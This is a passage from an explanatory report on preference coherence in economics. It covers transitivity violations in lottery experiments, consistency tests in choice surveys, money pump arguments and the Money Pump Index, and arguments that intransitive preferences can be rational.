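The same pooling also creates violations. About half of the participants violated transitivity in their pooled answers, far more than in any single round. Suppose someone ranks A1 first, D second and B1 third, and picks B1 over A1 by mistake one time in five. She appears indifferent between A1 and B1 in the pooled answers, although she prefers A1 to D and D to B1, which violates transitivity. If her one mistake had been between A1 and D, the pooled answers would still form a ranking.

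In the pooled answers, none of the 308 participants had a strict cycle, in which a person always chooses one lottery over a second, the second over a third and the third over the first. This is evidence against stable intransitive preferences among these lotteries, but a small minority could still have them. A person's cycle shows only if she answers 15 questions without a mistake. With a 5 percent error rate, this happens 46 percent of the time, so the result rules out a share above about 2 percent. With a 10 percent error rate, it rules out only shares above about 5 percent. These lotteries were also not designed to provoke cycles, unlike Butler and Pogrebna's.

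Pooled answers can't distinguish indifference from a ranking that changes. Of the 80 people with a stable ranking under the generous rule, 65 also met the conditions for having a strict ranking that can change from one moment to the next. Dohmen and Gerasimou used response times to divide these 65, assuming that people with settled preferences decide faster. They classed 40 as more likely to have one fixed ranking, possibly with ties, and 25 as more likely to have a changing one. The split is rough because the cutoff was the median time of 15 people.

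### Direct contradictions matter as much as cycles

Crawford and Pless concluded from their Danish data that transitivity matters little in practice, because most violations do not depend on it. That may be right, but it does not follow that households have coherent preferences. If Nora prefers curry to pasta on one occasion and pasta to curry on another, a single utility function would need both u(curry) > u(pasta) and u(pasta) > u(curry). No function can satisfy both, just as none can represent the cycle of three meals.

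Regret theory allows cycles, but it doesn't explain direct violations, because it still predicts that people will choose the same way from the same pair every time, apart from errors. Economists who find many direct violations and few separate indirect ones therefore need to explain why people change their answers. Possible explanations include mistakes, changing needs and indecision. If people make mistakes, expected utility can still describe what they want. If their needs change, the utility function must vary with circumstances. If they are undecided, their preferences are incomplete, which violates the first of the theorem's conditions.

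The lottery experiment contains some evidence of indecision. In every round, 15 or 16 percent of participants declined at least one choice, although it could cost them money. This was the only kind of violation that practice did not reduce. Twenty people declined the diluted pair all five times. Those lotteries had low prizes and probabilities such as 62.5 and 17.5 percent, so some of the 20 may have judged that the choice wasn't worth the effort. Either way, a survey that forces an answer would record a preference these people were not ready to state.

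### Does the link with personality show that the theory is real?

Many economists defend utility theory by saying that people behave as if they maximized utility. Milton Friedman compared them to an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he had solved the equations of motion. On this view, the theory has to predict behavior but doesn't have to describe anything in the mind. Crawford and Pless think their results support a stronger claim, that the theory captures something real about people.

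The strongest argument that the efficiency index reflects something about the person is that it is related to psychological scales developed independently of it. The index is calculated only from prices and purchases, without assumptions about what people like. The stress and self-control scales come from psychologists who had no interest in consumer theory. If low efficiency were just a by-product of messy daily data, there would be no reason for it to be related to how people feel. Yet stressed and financially worried people were more efficient in every version of the analysis, even among households with similar incomes.

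The weak point is the claim that a by-product of the data would be unrelated to people's feelings. The randomly drawn prices may reward bargain hunting, so if worried shoppers buy more on sale, worry and efficiency would be related even if the index did not measure coherence.

The agreement across specifications is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all use the same 1,664 households and the same index. When Crawford and Pless controlled for age, income and other characteristics, the coefficient for stress fell from 2.9 to 1.7 points and that for financial concerns from 3.6 to 1.7. Adding all seven personality scores to those characteristics raised the share of variation explained from 9.2 to 10.2 percent.

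A second reply is that worry may simply reduce mistakes by making people look at prices. Crawford and Pless believe something close to this themselves, and it doesn't refute them. A purchase can be a mistake only if the shopper wanted something else, so this explanation assumes that shoppers have preferences they can fail to act on. But it does limit what the result can show, because careful people would make fewer mistakes under any theory in which people have goals, including theories that allow cyclic preferences. The correlation also provides no evidence about the independence axiom, because buying groceries at known prices involves no lotteries.

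### When approximate coherence is enough

Few researchers need every respondent to be perfectly coherent. Many want an average, such as the share of voters who prefer one candidate or the value patients place on a lower risk of side effects.

Random mistakes do limited damage to a simple share. If a share p of people prefer A to B and everyone has an error rate of e, the share who choose A is

p(1 − 2e) + e.

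If 70 percent prefer A and the error rate is 10 percent, then 66 percent will choose A. The errors move the estimate toward one half but not past it, so the majority still chooses A. In the usual statistical models of choice, extra noise shrinks all the coefficients by about the same proportion, so their ratios, which measure the rate at which people trade one attribute for another, stay roughly the same.

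The lottery experiment suggests that people's preferences are often close to coherent. By the last round, 78.5 percent of participants made choices that fit a strict ranking with at most one exception out of 15. Fewer than one in forty simulated participants who chose at random came that close.

The approximation fails when mistakes push in one direction or vary between groups. In Andersson and colleagues' example of Ann and Beth, which shows the first problem, Beth's mistakes alone distort how cautious she looks. When error rates vary between groups, a survey can show a difference in taste that doesn't exist. If 70 percent of both men and women prefer A, but men have an error rate of 5 percent and women one of 15 percent, then 68 percent of men and 64 percent of women will choose A.

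We also can't infer one person's preferences from an average. An adviser who uses expected utility to choose a client's pension plan needs that client's preferences to be coherent, even if errors cancel out across many clients.

### Dropping inconsistent respondents

Many researchers try to reduce the damage by leaving out people who contradict themselves. This is common in discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose repeatedly between options described by a few attributes, such as treatments with different risks and costs. The researchers exclude anyone who changes an answer to a repeated question or picks an option that is worse in every respect, on the grounds that someone who didn't read the questions has given no information about their preferences.

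Attention tests are poor at identifying respondents who answer at random. Suppose 20 of 200 respondents answer at random and the other 180 have an error rate of 10 percent. If a question with two options is repeated, half of the random respondents, or 10 people, will change their answer. So will 18 percent of the others, or about 32 people. If everyone who changes their answer is excluded, about three-quarters of those excluded will have been paying attention, and half of the random respondents will still be in the sample.

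In *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* (2022), Jonker and co-authors reviewed such tests and tried them in four new surveys. In all but one scenario, the added questions did considerably worse than a statistical test that needs no extra questions. That test fits a model to everyone's answers and calculates how well the model predicts each person's choices, since someone who answers at random is hard to predict. Each added question also takes the place of a question that would have given the researchers information about preferences.

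People can have good reasons for an answer that looks wrong. MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, asked respondents who failed a test to explain their answers. Of 201 respondents, 34 failed, and about four in ten of these gave reasons other than inattention or a mental shortcut. MacDonald and colleagues recommend treating a failure as an unexpected answer to investigate.

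MacDonald and colleagues also examined respondents who always choose the option that is best on one attribute. These respondents may be ignoring everything else to save effort, or may care about that attribute so much that nothing else could outweigh it. A fixed cutoff can't distinguish the two. Depending on the attribute, a respondent had to choose this way in 8 to 10 of the 12 questions before the model gave an even chance that they were deciding by that attribute alone. MacDonald and colleagues prefer to keep everyone and let the model estimate how many people belong to each type. When they did this, two of the estimated coefficients differed significantly from those of a model that treated everyone alike, so ignoring the problem also affects the estimates.

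Excluding respondents who fail consistency tests can also make a sample less representative. In Özdemir and colleagues' health surveys, white, better-educated and higher-income women failed fewer tests, so dropping those who fail gives these women more weight. The problem is worse for research on transitivity, because removing inconsistent respondents before counting cycles lowers the count. It may also remove the people with real intransitive preferences, leaving an average that describes only the people who fit the theory.

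### What a money pump proves

So far, this report has treated cycles as evidence about whether a theory describes how people choose. Expected utility is also a theory of how people ought to choose. The usual argument for its transitivity requirement is the money pump, in which a dealer charges the stamp collector for each swap around her cycle until she is back at stamp A, 30 cents poorer. The argument assumes that she will pay for each swap she prefers and that no rational person would accept a sure loss.

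A collector who thinks ahead can escape. Suppose the dealer leaves for good if she refuses an offer, and she knows what he plans to offer. She reasons backward:

- If she ever holds B, she will pay for A, and will then be 30 cents down with the stamp she started with.
- So when she holds C and he offers B, accepting really means ending up with A and 30 cents less. She prefers C to A, so she refuses.
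- So when she holds A and he offers C, accepting means keeping C for 10 cents. She thinks that a good price and accepts.

A person with cyclic preferences makes one trade, ends up with a stamp she prefers and loses nothing by her own standards. This defense depends on the dealer leaving after she refuses an offer. If he can keep coming back with the same offer, she has to reason differently and may not be safe.

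Economists can also use the money pump to measure how much an inconsistency could cost. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who buys three baskets at different prices.

| Prices on | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 | Cost of basket 3 | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 | 8 | 15 | Basket 1 |
| Day 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 | Basket 2 |
| Day 3 | 12 | 13 | 15 | Basket 3 |

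On day 1 she paid 3 more for basket 1 than basket 2 would have cost, and on day 2 she paid 2 more for basket 2 than basket 1 would have cost. A dealer who sold her both upgrades would make 5, or 25 percent of the 20 she spent on those two days. Her choices between baskets 2 and 3 contradict each other in the same way, and a dealer could make 3 out of 24, or 12.5 percent. The chain through all three baskets would give him 7 out of 35, or 20 percent, a smaller share than from the first pair. The Money Pump Index is the average of these three percentages, about 19 percent.

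The average cost is hard to calculate because a record of 25 purchases has more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten. Kader estimates it from random samples of cycles. In American grocery data, the estimates for 396 households that violated GARP were close to what researchers had obtained from cycles of at most four purchases, so including longer cycles didn't change the average cost much.

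A dealer can sometimes make a sure profit from a coherent customer. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) uses a broader definition, under which a pump exists whenever a dealer could profit by trading the shopper's baskets between periods and end with the same stock. Nora bought two curries and two pastas at $2 each in her holiday week, and one of each at $1 the next week. In the first week the dealer sells her the large basket for $8 and buys the small one for $4. In the second he sells her the small one for $2 and buys the large one for $4. He makes $2, although her purchases satisfy GARP. She would be safe from this kind of pump only if she had a utility function in which an extra dollar is always worth the same to her, and coherence doesn't require that.

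### Can a cycle be rational?

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitive preferences only in some cases. He holds that people choose by comparing options, and that the value a person attaches to a difference between two options need not grow in proportion to the difference. The values of several small differences therefore need not add up to the value of the overall difference.

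Suppose Nora has three job offers. The first pays $40,000 and leaves her two free hours a day, the second pays $50,000 and leaves one, and the third pays $60,000 and leaves none. She gives each free hour 1.5 points. A $10,000 difference in pay seems minor to her and gets 1 point, but a $20,000 difference seems large and gets 4.

| Comparison | Points for pay | Points for free time | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
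| First and second job | 1 | 1.5 | First |
| Second and third job | 1 | 1.5 | Second |
| First and third job | 4 | 3 | Third |

Nora's preferences form a cycle, though she has applied her own standard correctly. A defender of transitivity will reply that the standard itself is mistaken. Going from the first job to the third is the same change as going to the second and then to the third, so its value should not depend on how she divides it up. Baumann would say that this argument assumes each job has a value apart from the comparison, which he denies. He concedes that his view can lead to hard choices. If all three jobs are on offer at once, Nora prefers another job to whichever one she takes.

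Neither side can settle this by pointing out that cycles exist. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) uses rock-paper-scissors to illustrate that a cycle is contradictory only if we also assume transitivity. That is correct, but "beats" in a game is not the same relation as "prefers". Preferences, unlike the rules of the game, guide what people do with their lives, so the argument has to be about what preferences are for.

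A rule that sometimes produces cycles may still be worth using. The two-out-of-three rule that May's students seem to have followed gives a clear answer for every pair without requiring people to weigh looks against money. If cycles are rare in the choices a person faces and nobody exploits them, the effort saved may matter more than the occasional bad choice.

The share of people with cycles is therefore a poor measure of irrationality, even if researchers could remove every careless answer. People who guess between options they like equally can produce cycles without being worse off, and a participant in the Dutch experiment who always chose the same account would lose money even though her choices were consistent.
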